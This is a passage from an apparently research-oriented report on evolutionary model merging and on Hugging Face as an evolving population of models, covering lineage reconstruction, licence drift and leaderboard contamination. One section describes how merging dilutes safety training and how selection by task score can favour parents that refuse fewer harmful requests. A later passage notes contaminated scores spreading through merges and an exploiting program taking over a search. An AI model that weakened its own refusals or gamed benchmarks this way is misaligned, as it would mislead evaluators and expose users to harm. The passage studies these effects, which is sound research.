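Suppose the ancestor has weights (1.0, 2.0), a mathematics model has (1.8, 2.1) and a Japanese model has (0.7, 2.9). Their task vectors are (0.8, 0.1) and (−0.3, 0.9). Mathematical ability depends on the first weight and Japanese ability on the second, and the smaller change in each vector is incidental.

| Merge | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.25 | 2.5 |
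| Both task vectors added in full | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| TIES, keeping each model's larger change | 1.8 | 2.9 |

A plain average keeps only part of each skill. Adding both vectors in full still leaves the Japanese model's incidental change of −0.3 cancelling some of the mathematics skill, which is called interference. TIES resets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero and averages the rest, which keeps both important changes. If the −0.3 had been too large to reset, TIES would have compared it with the +0.8, chosen the sign with the larger total and ignored the −0.3.

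DARE deletes a random share p of the weight changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, the mathematics vector (0.8, 0.1) might become (1.6, 0) or (0, 0.2), but its average over random deletions is still (0.8, 0.1). The errors could be large with only two weights, but they largely cancel across billions of weights, and fewer changes are left to conflict when the models are merged.

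### Evolving a merge recipe

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025), Akiba, Shing and colleagues used evolution to choose merge settings that people had previously picked by intuition. They wanted a model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese, so they merged a Japanese model with two English mathematics models, all descended from Mistral 7B, a small open model.

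In weight space, every candidate is a new merge of the same three parent models. The search evolves only six numbers, a mixing weight and a density for each parent. Density is the share of a parent's changes that the merge keeps. The search algorithm, CMA-ES, draws a batch of these six-number genomes from a bell-shaped distribution and scores the resulting models. It then moves the distribution towards the best genomes and adjusts its width and shape. The default batch size for six numbers is nine, so the search's 1,000 candidates made up about 111 generations.

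Merging in layer space leaves the weights within each layer unchanged, and the genome describes which layers the input passes through. Two 32-layer models, laid end to end and repeated three times, give 192 positions. The genome has an on/off switch for each position and scaling factors for the signals between layers. CMA-ES ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates. The layers can come from unrelated model families, which weight-space merging doesn't allow.

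Fitness was accuracy on Japanese translations of 1,069 problems from the test set of GSM8k, a collection of school mathematics problems. Akiba and colleagues first tried the GSM8k training set, but the scores were unreliable because the mathematics models had already been trained on it. For the search in layer space, they set aside 200 of the 1,069 problems to choose the final candidate. The final test used 250 other problems and counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

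| Model | Japanese mathematics | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics parents | 18.4 and 30.0 | 60.1 and 56.5 |
| Merge in weight space | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Merge in layer space | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both combined | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| DARE with TIES, standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best fine-tuned parent | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 | – |

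These results are for small models from 2023 and 2024. The 17-point gain over standard settings is far larger than chance would explain on 250 problems, but the 3-point difference between the weight-space and combined merges is only about one standard error. One of the mathematics parents scored 83.2 on the English benchmark but only 18.4 on the Japanese test. The merge therefore mostly combined two abilities its parents already had, and it lost some of the mathematical ability.

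The comparison doesn't show that evolution was necessary, because the standard settings were a single untuned recipe, whereas the search tried 1,000. A baseline equivalent to independent sampling would have tried 1,000 random settings of the same six numbers. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that when only mixing coefficients vary, Bayesian optimisation, which predicts promising settings from earlier results, reaches competitive quality with far fewer evaluations.

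The choice of parents matters too. When Akiba and colleagues added eight irrelevant models, such as a German and a biomedical one, the score fell from 50.0 to 40.8. (The 50.0 is for the original three parents in a slightly modified search.)

They also merged the Japanese model with the language part of LLaVA 1.6, which answers questions about images. The scores measure how much a model's answers overlap with reference answers.

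| Model | Questions about everyday images | Questions about images of Japan |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 (parent) | 14.3 | 41.1 |
| Japanese Stable VLM, trained on Japanese data | – | 40.5 |
| TIES, standard settings | 16.0 | 46.5 |
| Evolved in weight space | 19.7 | 51.2 |
| Evolved in both spaces | 20.4 | 47.6 |

The test on images of Japan has only 50 questions, and plain TIES already achieved about half of the gain there.

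Sakana AI's *Evolutionary Model Merge* (2024) reports that the method is now part of mergekit and Optuna Hub, two widely used open-source tools. Sakana AI has also used it to build image generators and more Japanese vision models.

### Populations of merged models

Two later Sakana AI systems let merged models become parents. Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, combined three versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned for coding, one for operating-system tasks and one for database queries. CycleQD keeps a MAP-Elites archive for each skill. The coding archive is a 15 × 15 grid defined by scores on the other two tasks, and each cell keeps the model with the highest coding score. The archives take turns supplying parents, and every child can enter all three. At the end, the system merges the best model from each archive into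 a single model.

The final model averaged 52.4% across the three tasks, compared with 45.6% for the best single expert, 46.7% for a plain average of the experts and 47.0% for one model fine-tuned on all the data. NSGA-II, an older evolutionary method for optimizing several objectives, reached 51.6%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the rotating archives. In the ablations, which have no error bars, ordinary MAP-Elites scored 47.6%. Rotating the archives raised this to 49.4%, adding a mutation step raised it to 51.7%, and favouring parents that did well on all tasks raised it to 52.4%.

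*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) introduced M2N2, which merges two models at a time, splitting their weights at a random point. A child of models A and B might be a mix of 30% A and 70% B before that point, and the reverse after it. Children become parents, so split points accumulate over generations, and nobody has to decide in advance which blocks of weights to mix together.

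M2N2 preserves variety through competition for data. Each question j supplies a fixed amount of fitness c_j, which the models that solve it share:

f(θ_i) = Σ_j c_j × s(x_j | θ_i) / z_j

Here s is model i's score on question j, and z_j is the whole population's total score on that question. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If four near-identical models each solve questions 1 to 3 and a fifth solves only question 4, with each question worth one point, the four get 0.75 each and the fifth gets 1, although it has the lowest raw score.

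The method draws the first parent according to this fitness and the second according to attraction. Attraction adds up the questions that a candidate answers better than the first parent, again giving more weight to rarely solved questions. If the first parent is one of the four similar models, the other three have an attraction of 0 and the fifth model has an attraction of 1.

Abrantes and colleagues merged a mathematics model with an agent trained to shop on a simulated website. Every method had 1,000 evaluations, and the scores for the merging methods are averages over three runs.

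| Model or method | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Plain genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES, one coefficient per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

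Abrantes and colleagues say that attraction and split points are both crucial, but removing attraction lowered the score by only half a point, well within the variation between runs. The 3.4-point lead over the genetic algorithm is more convincing. All the merged models lost much of their mathematical ability. Sending each question to the right parent model would have given an average score of 81.6.

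Gilestro found a similar shortfall. On hard tasks with 7-billion-parameter models, averaging the weights of three specialists scored 0.41, no better than the best specialist, while routing each question to the right specialist scored 0.50. On easier tasks, merged models beat every parent, 0.87 to 0.81.

### Diversity in merged populations

Abrantes and colleagues measured diversity in behaviour by calculating an entropy for each training question, which is 0 when all models are right or all are wrong, and 1 when the population is evenly split. In the plain genetic algorithm, entropy fell almost to zero as the archive converged on a single solution. In M2N2, it rose early and then declined gradually, while the share of questions that at least one model could solve stayed high. MAP-Elites had the highest entropy but solved fewer questions because it reserved cells for weak models.

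This is some of the clearest evidence that selection causes diversity loss in a current system, because the methods merged models in the same way but used different rules for choosing survivors and parents. In a separate test on handwritten digits, Abrantes and colleagues varied only the strength of the competition for data. With less competition, the search improved faster at first but converged earlier on worse models. They did not report diversity for that test.

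Merging also narrows a population by itself. If every child were the plain average of two parents picked at random, the variance of each weight across the population would halve each generation, and less than 0.1% would remain after ten. Gilestro compares this to Fleeming Jenkin's 1867 objection to Darwin that a rare useful variant would be diluted away if offspring were blends of their parents. In the digit experiment, entropy fell faster when the genetic algorithm used merging than when it used mutation alone, which is consistent with this reasoning. None of these experiments includes a neutral control, so the size of the effect in a real merged population is unknown.

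### Overfitting the fitness set

Merge searches test many candidates on the same questions, so luck can inflate the winner's score, as it does in searches over programs. On the 1,069 problems Akiba and colleagues used, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so picking the best of 1,000 candidates could inflate the winner's score by at most about 5 points. The actual inflation is probably much smaller, because similar merges tend to get the same questions right. With 100 questions, the limit would be about 16 points.

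These studies mainly report scores on held-out tests, which this inflation doesn't affect. But they omit the winner's score on the fitness set, so readers can't tell how much it overfitted. Kuroki and colleagues attribute one drop in score to overfitting. Their final score was 49.4% without mutation and 48.5% when they mutated merged models with ordinary random noise. Restricting mutations to rescaling the main components of each task vector raised the score to 51.7%. The 0.9-point drop is weak evidence of overfitting, since it comes from one comparison and noise can also damage a model without overfitting.

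M2N2's fitness set takes its mathematics questions from the GSM8k training set, which Akiba and colleagues had rejected because mathematics models had trained on it. If the mathematics parent had also seen these questions, selection may have rewarded offspring for remembering answers. The held-out test protects the reported scores from this, but the search may still have kept the wrong models.

Using less compute for evaluation could make overfitting worse. *MERGE³* (2025) estimates a merged model's accuracy from a reduced set of questions, assuming that the model's abilities are a linear mix of its parents'. Its developers acknowledge that interference can break this assumption, but argue that it holds for the merges they care about, those that improve on their parents.

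### When the parents' skills run out

CycleQD's merging rule limits how much novelty it can produce. A child's weights are

θ_child = θ_base + [ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂)] τ₁ + [ω₂/(ω₁ + ω₂)] τ₂

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the parents' task vectors, and ω₁ and ω₂ are random numbers. The two fractions always add up to 1. With three experts and no mutation, every descendant is therefore a mix of three task vectors whose shares sum to 1, so two numbers describe any model the search can ever make, however many generations it runs. Kuroki and colleagues added mutation to escape this restriction. Split points relax it too, since different stretches of the weights can have different mixes.

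Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, saw the gains from repeated merging level off in a small experiment. They started from three models descended from Mistral 7B and repeatedly merged the best ones. The best average over three benchmarks rose from 66.28 for the top parent to 66.84 and then 68.72, but the next generation reached only 68.59. By then, the models being merged differed from their ancestor in nearly the same way (a similarity of about 0.95). Merging a less similar pair (0.24) produced a model that averaged 69.06.

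Hu and colleagues compare the stalled merges to inbreeding. Their remedy gained only 0.34 points, and they used the same scores to guide the search and measure its result, so the gain could be due to chance. The plateau is easier to believe, because merging nearly identical models can't change much.

Gilestro tested merging over six generations in a population of models that kept learning. Three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model each learned one new skill per generation, in different orders, and could average their weight changes with a partner's. Gilestro ran each policy with three seeds.

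| Policy | Final accuracy over six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge with another lineage every generation | 0.27 |
| Merge with own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Merge only if the child beats the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge through generation 2, then stop | 0.793 |
| One model learns all six skills alone | 0.80 |

Merging gave an early lead (0.68 against 0.60 at the start) that didn't last. By the end, every lineage had learned all six skills, so merging could add no new ones, and one set of added weights seems to reach at most about 0.80. Lineages that had to merge every generation collapsed. Gilestro expected conflicting answer formats, such as "yes/no" against "1/2", to determine when the collapse happened, but shifting the conflict by four generations didn't change the timing. The remaining possible causes are the lineages' longer training and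 the growing number of skills, which increased together in every experiment.

Newer methods change how the search proposes merges. *EvoGM* (2026) trains a model to generate mixing coefficients like those that scored well, and uses the best merges as parents for the next round. If all the merged models' skills come from the original parents, this should help the search reach its best possible result sooner, but it is less clear that it would improve that result.

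Researchers still disagree about which models merge well. Kuroki and colleagues merged six pairs of image-analysis models and found a correlation of 0.83 between the similarity of the parents' weights and the quality of the merge. But the three worst pairs all included the same model, one that outlines leaves, so the correlation could be due to that model alone. Gilestro tested 39 pairs of language-model specialists. Weight similarity at first looked like the best predictor of a bad merge, but its correlation with the damage fell from 0.60 to 0.03 once the test included pairs that shared training data without conflicting. The share of questions on which the parents disagreed was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45.

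### What happens to safety training

Safety training is also a change to the weights, so a merge can dilute it. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) warns that a single unsafe parent can make the merged model unsafe. Gilestro's results suggest a reason. A safe parent refuses a harmful request and an unsafe one answers it, and a merged model can't follow both of these conflicting conventions.

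*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured the dilution by merging each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its untuned base model. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell as the base model's share rose, and levelled off near the base model's score of roughly 43–60%. Scores for hazardous knowledge hardly moved (60–62% for Qwen), so merging weakened the models' restraint without adding dangerous knowledge.

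The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the ancestor, which anyone can already download. The measurements roughly support this for these two models, but it isn't guaranteed for merges in general. Merges of specialists can outperform every parent, as in the Japanese mathematics results, and the same could happen with a harmful skill. People who replace an instruction-tuned model with the merge also lose some protection, regardless of how safe the ancestor was.

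*AlignMerge* (2025) reports subtler failures of plain merging. Some answers to harmful requests passed a standard toxicity filter but had drifted from the safety-tuned parent's behaviour. The paper's method constrains the merge to stay close to that parent.

An evolutionary search adds a risk because it sets the parents' proportions by task score. If the parent that refuses the fewest harmful requests is also the best at the task, selection will give it more weight. Unscored traits don't always disappear. M2N2's image generator, for example, still understood English prompts after evolving only on Japanese captions. But Akiba and colleagues left alignment out of their study, and Kuroki and colleagues checked for lost abilities in coding, reasoning, reading and common sense, not for changes in refusals. CycleQD could treat refusal of harmful requests as a fourth skill with its own archive.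 The score would also need to include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would score highest.

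## Model hubs as evolving populations

In CycleQD and M2N2, a researcher's program decides which merged models survive. On a model hub, a website where people publish trained models and download other people's, each uploader decides which models to build on, instead of a central program. Hugging Face is the largest hub. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,556,240 models there on 3 February 2026.

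### What a hub records

Each model has a page with its upload date, licence, languages, task and number of downloads. The uploader can also name the model it came from and say how it was made.

| Record | Models, February 2026 | Biological counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 243,502 | Offspring with mutations | The uploader chooses the training data for a purpose |
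| Adapter, a small trained add-on | 270,177 | Offspring with mutations | It can't run without the parent's weights |
| Quantised copy, with less precise weights | 124,908 | Near-identical copy | It almost never has offspring |
| Merge | 14,455 | Recombination | It can have more than two parents |
| Licence, language, task | – | Inherited traits | An uploader can change them by editing a label |
| Downloads | – | None | A download leaves no new model behind |

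A model's nearest equivalent of reproductive success is the number of models that others derive from it. Downloads are a poor substitute. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, point out that automated testing inflates download counts, while a company that copies a model once and runs it for years adds only one download. Download counts also miss indirect influence. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that half of the models with descendants had fewer downloads than their descendants combined. In the same data, 99.41% of quantised models had no descendants, since people prefer to build on the full-precision original.

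Models on a hub also don't expire with age or compete for space. People can still build new models from one released in 2022, unless its owner has deleted it. Selection therefore depends almost entirely on which models people choose as parents.

### Family trees built from metadata

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the pages of 1.86 million models and linked each one to the parent its uploader had named. The family tree of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, has 147 members across five generations. The original model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantised copies. Only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own.

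To measure relatedness, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA. They turned the text into term counts, gave rare terms more weight, and compared models by the angle between the resulting vectors. They used only fine-tunes, so each model had a single parent. Members of a family resembled each other far more than random pairs did, but siblings resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

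Random mutation would make models more similar to their parent than to their siblings. If each child has a 15% chance of changing a trait, it keeps the parent's version 85% of the time, but two siblings both keep it only 72% of the time and rarely change to the same new value. For siblings to be more similar to each other than to their parent, they have to change in the same direction, for instance when every fine-tune of a multilingual model lists only English.

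Some of the effect may come from how similarity is measured. If the compared text includes the label that names the parent, siblings share a label that the parent doesn't have. Large families also dominate the average, because a model with 500 children supplies 124,750 pairs of siblings and a model with two children supplies one. Many pairs could therefore come from a few parents whose children were all processed with the same software.

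Laufer and colleagues then looked at single traits.

- **Licences** changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive ones. The most common changes from Google's Gemma licence, which obliges people to pass its terms on, were to the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which have no such terms.
- **Languages** became fewer from parent to child and drifted towards English, with no comparable drift towards Chinese.
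- **Documentation** shrank. A child's description was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models' descriptions contained a phrase such as "automatically generated".

To test whether licences tended to change in one direction, they ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran the same way. In the best order, 84% of all changes did. They attribute the drift to pressure from markets and developers, and suggest that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

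These are changes between parent and child, so they are evidence of biased mutation. Every child counts equally, including those that never have offspring. Selection for permissive licences would show up as more offspring for permissive models than for their restrictive siblings, which Laufer and colleagues didn't compare. They trace the automatic descriptions to fine-tuning software, and a default setting or a careless uploader could change a licence just as easily, so the cause of the drift may often be mundane.

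*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports the opposite trend in downloads, where licences allowing open use are losing share, mainly to licences with rules on acceptable use. Both trends can hold at once, because new base models with stricter terms can be released faster than their descendants drop those terms.

### Descent from the weights

Metadata is a poor analogue of DNA because an uploader can change it without changing the model. The weights carry the inherited traits that affect behaviour. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites a finding that adversarial prompts tuned on a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts tuned on unrelated models do. A fine-tuned model with a new name and licence can therefore keep its ancestor's weaknesses.

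Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, showed that the weights can also reveal descent. Their method, MoTHer, takes three steps:

1. It measures the distance between the weights of every pair of models, which is small for parents and children. In a test tree of 21 models, weight distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps between models.
2. It decides which of two neighbours is the parent, using kurtosis, E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])². This quantity is large when a few weights w lie very far from the mean μ. It tends to rise during general pretraining and fall during fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model with the lower kurtosis is probably the child.
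3. It joins the models into the tree with the smallest total distance, with a penalty for links that run against the kurtosis.

MoTHer recovered 83% to 100% of the links, including their direction, on sets of 105 image models trained for the purpose. It did much worse on real models from Hugging Face, where uploaders had posted duplicates, quantised copies, merges and long series of versions from one training run.

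The 2025 paper by Horwitz and colleagues replaced kurtosis with upload dates, since 99.73% of documented parents were older than their children. It also treated quantised copies and duplicates as having no children. Weight distance alone doesn't distinguish a chain of versions saved during one training run from siblings trained with slightly different settings. The new method separates them using upload times, because models in a chain that are close in weights are also close in upload time.

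| Share of links recovered | Qwen2.5-0.5B family | Llama-3.2-1B family | Stable Diffusion 2 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most popular parent | 15% | 25% | 37% |
| MoTHer | 33% | 19% | 51% |
| 2025 method | 79% | 80% | 85% |

These figures are high enough for correcting totals but too low for tracing long lineages. If errors are independent, a method that gets 80% of links right correctly reconstructs a five-step lineage about a third of the time. The test was also easier than reconstructing the whole hub, because Horwitz and colleagues kept at most three childless offspring per parent, and they checked the answers against the parentage that uploaders had declared.

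Newer methods do better on narrower questions. Bin Adil and Aamir's *modelDNA* (2026) identified the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 real models with documented ancestry. It also recovered the mixing weights of a published merge to within 0.011. Thakur and Khoury's *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) distinguished true descendants from distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's answers without inheriting its weights. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats finding a model family and tracing descent within it as separate problems.

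### How missing parents distort the counts

The field that names a model's parent is optional and unverified. Wei and colleagues could extract a valid parent for only 750,495 models, 29% of the total. An unknown number of the others are original models.

Missing records distort the genealogy. A derived model with no named parent looks like a new founder, which inflates the number of independent lineages. An uploader may also name the original base model and skip the fine-tune in between, which Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen often found in descriptions they checked by hand. If A produced B and B produced C, but C's uploader names A, then A appears to have two children and B none. Trees therefore look shallower than they are, and famous models appear to have more direct descendants. Deletions also break links between models. Of 33,870 models that others named as a source, 1,612 no longer existed,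 and one deleted version of Stable Diffusion left 3,038 broken references.

Missing parent records leave each family's share of derivatives accurate only if every family has the same rate of missing records. Suppose two families each have 100 new derivatives, but uploaders name the parent for 60 in one and 30 in the other. The first then appears to have two thirds of the total instead of half. Software that fills in the parent automatically could easily create such a difference.

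### Which base families dominate

Lambert and Brand track derivatives of about 1,500 prominent language models. They rely on each derivative's declared parent, and exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and re-uploads in formats meant for running models on personal computers.

| Date | Leader | Share of new derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | European models, mainly from Mistral | 58% |
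| August 2024 | Llama, from Meta | 44% |
| May 2025 onwards | Qwen, from Alibaba | 40% or more |
| February 2026 | Qwen | 69% |

Qwen had 1% in January 2024. Llama fell from its peak to 11% in 18 months, and European models fell to 4% in about two years. The February figure may overstate Qwen's normal position because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month.

Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, uses a convenient summary of such shares, the effective number of founders:

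N_eff = 1 / Σ p_i²

Here p_i is the share of founder i. Ten founders with equal shares give a value of 10, and one founder with a 100% share gives 1. In February 2026 Qwen had 69% and Llama had 11%, so the effective number of families was about two, regardless of how the remaining 20% was divided.

This is a loss of diversity among developers, but not a takeover by one lineage. The Qwen brand covers many separately trained models of different sizes and generations, which is why Laufer and colleagues treat Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as unrelated. Most of the new models come from the same developer but don't share a parent. Models of one brand may still resemble each other if the developer reuses its data and methods, which a genealogy of weights doesn't show.

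Qwen has a smaller share of model use than of derived models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, DeepSeek's models accounted for 31% of the text that open models processed in January 2026, and Xiaomi's for 27%.

Cebrian studies how a new kind of model enters the hub. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, became common in the main open families only in 2024 and 2025. They rarely arose by fine-tuning text models. Of 22,928 fine-tunes of text models, 50 were vision-language models. Among vision-language models made by fine-tuning, 94.5% had a vision-language parent. One document-reading model, Donut, is the parent in 28% of fine-tuning links between vision-language models, and the top three parents together account for 49%.

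Cebrian compares this to the founder effect in biology, in which a few individuals start a new population and their traits spread through it. About 60% of vision-language models have no recorded parent, but this overstates how many started from scratch. Cebrian acknowledges that missing records inflate the figure, and many of these models contain an existing language model that the uploader may not have named. Still, the evidence shows that ordinary fine-tuning seldom changes a model's kind, so the hub depends on a few developers for new kinds.

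### The Open LLM Leaderboard

For about two years, the Open LLM Leaderboard gave the hub something close to a shared evaluator. Hugging Face launched it in 2023 and ranked submitted models by their average score on public tests (six in the first version). Anyone could submit a model, which suited merging well because one person could produce many candidates with little compute. People could also use the ranking to choose which models to merge next.

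Many merges reached the top of the leaderboard, though they make up only about 2% of the models in Wei's network. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, the user gate369 claimed that their models consistently took top positions.

Many of these scores were unreliable because of contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the test questions. Merging passes on at least some of the memorised answers. In *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, a user traced this through Garrulus and Turdus, two models with 7 billion weights. The developer of Turdus had described it as a less contaminated version. The user listed merges containing Turdus, including merges of merges, and wrote that every model of that size ranked above a certain one appeared to be contaminated. In *🚩 Report*, another user, SimSim93, found Garrulus among the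 parents of a different merge, and the person who replied agreed that Hugging Face should flag it.

A small amount of contamination can noticeably change a model's ranking. If a model gains 12 points on one of six tests by memorising it, its average rises by 2 points, which can move it up many places when scores are close. People looking for good parents then choose that model, and the exploit spreads through users who never intended to cheat. An exploiting program took over an AdaEvolve seed by the same process, except that one algorithm made the selections instead of many separate people. The evidence for model hubs is much weaker because it consists of users' reports. Nobody in these discussions measured how many points a merge inherited, which would require testing parents and offspring on fresh questions of the same type.

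The leaderboard's maintainers changed the rules several times, hiding merges by default, asking uploaders to label them, and flagging contaminated models. gate369 objected that hiding merges alongside flagged and deleted models made all merging look suspect. In 2024 Hugging Face replaced the tests with harder ones. According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, some models moved by as many as 59 places. Contamination can't explain all of that movement, because harder tests would reorder uncontaminated models too. Labels remained unreliable. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, a user complained about merges that passed as trained models, and the maintainers offered to flag any that people reported.

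Qwen's share of new derivatives kept growing after Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in 2025, which suggests that the ranking wasn't the main cause of concentration among base families. An effect of the leaderboard is more likely to show up in merging, because the ranking gave merges a visible reward. Wei's total covers the hub's whole history, so checking whether merging declined after the closure would require a monthly count of new merges as a share of all new derivatives.

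### What copying alone would produce

A model may be popular because it is good, because people copy each other, because it came out at the right moment, or because the platform shows it first. Hugging Face sorts models by a "trending" score whose formula it doesn't publish, as Horwitz and colleagues note. Any of these causes can concentrate the offspring on a few parents, but only the first is selection on quality.

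A neutral copying model shows what to expect when quality has no effect on uploaders' choices. Each new uploader picks an existing derivative at random and uses the same base model. Suppose two equally good base models, A and B, have one derivative each, and four more uploaders arrive.

| Final derivatives of A and B | Chance if uploaders copy | Chance if each tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 20% | 6.25% |
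| 4 and 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 and 3 | 20% | 37.5% |
| 2 and 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 1 and 5 | 20% | 6.25% |

If two identical base models start with one derivative each, and each new uploader copies the choice behind a randomly picked existing derivative, the chance of a 5-to-1 split in either direction after four uploads is 40%. It would be 12.5% if uploaders chose independently at random. A large imbalance remains likely as uploads accumulate. After 100 more, every possible split is equally likely, so there is about a 40% chance that one of the two models holds at least 80% of the derivatives. A base model's dominance is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

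Copying also explains much of the shape of the network. Wei and colleagues found that the number of models with k derivatives falls roughly as k^(−1.92), so a few models have very many derivatives and most have none. If a fraction m of uploaders start with a base nobody has used, and the rest copy earlier uploaders' choices, the exponent is 1 + 1/(1 − m), or 2.1 when m is 10%. This model can't produce an exponent below 2, so the hub is slightly more concentrated than it predicts. The gap could be explained by any one of a falling rate of new bases, real differences in quality, or uploaders naming a famous ancestor instead of the true parent.

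Wei and colleagues also calculated a disruption index for 29,286 models that had both a parent and offspring. Over the 90 days after a model's release,

MDI = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

where X counts new models derived only from it, Z those derived only from its parents, and Y those derived from both. The average was −0.53, which means that people mostly went on using the parent. They take this as a sign that development follows established paths. Neutral copying predicts it as well. A parent that already has many derivatives will attract far more copies than a newcomer. If 100 new models use the parent and 2 use its child, the child's index is −0.96, even if the child is just as good.

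The turnover is harder to explain by plain copying. Under neutral copying, uploaders copy each family in proportion to its size, so a family's expected share never rises above its current one. A family with 1% of new derivatives therefore has at most a 1 in 69 chance of ever reaching 69%. The chance that some small family would do so is higher, but even if all the families as small as Qwen had held 20% between them, that chance would be at most 29%. Two changes of leader in two years suggest that newcomers have some advantage.

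That advantage could be recency rather than quality, since a preference for new models would produce the same turnover and Alibaba releases new Qwen models often. Lambert and Brand credit Qwen 2.5, released in September 2024, with starting Qwen's rise in derivatives, and Meta's peak likewise followed the release of Llama 3.1.

In December 2024 DeepSeek V3 put Chinese models ahead of American ones on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, but Qwen gained the derivatives. DeepSeek's leading models have hundreds of billions of weights, while Qwen comes in many small sizes, and models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. This looks like selection for models that ordinary users can afford to retrain, although Qwen's frequent releases would also have helped.

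A better test would be to compare base models of similar size released in the same month and check whether the higher-scoring ones gained more derivatives than expected from their existing popularity. If copying were neutral, they would not.
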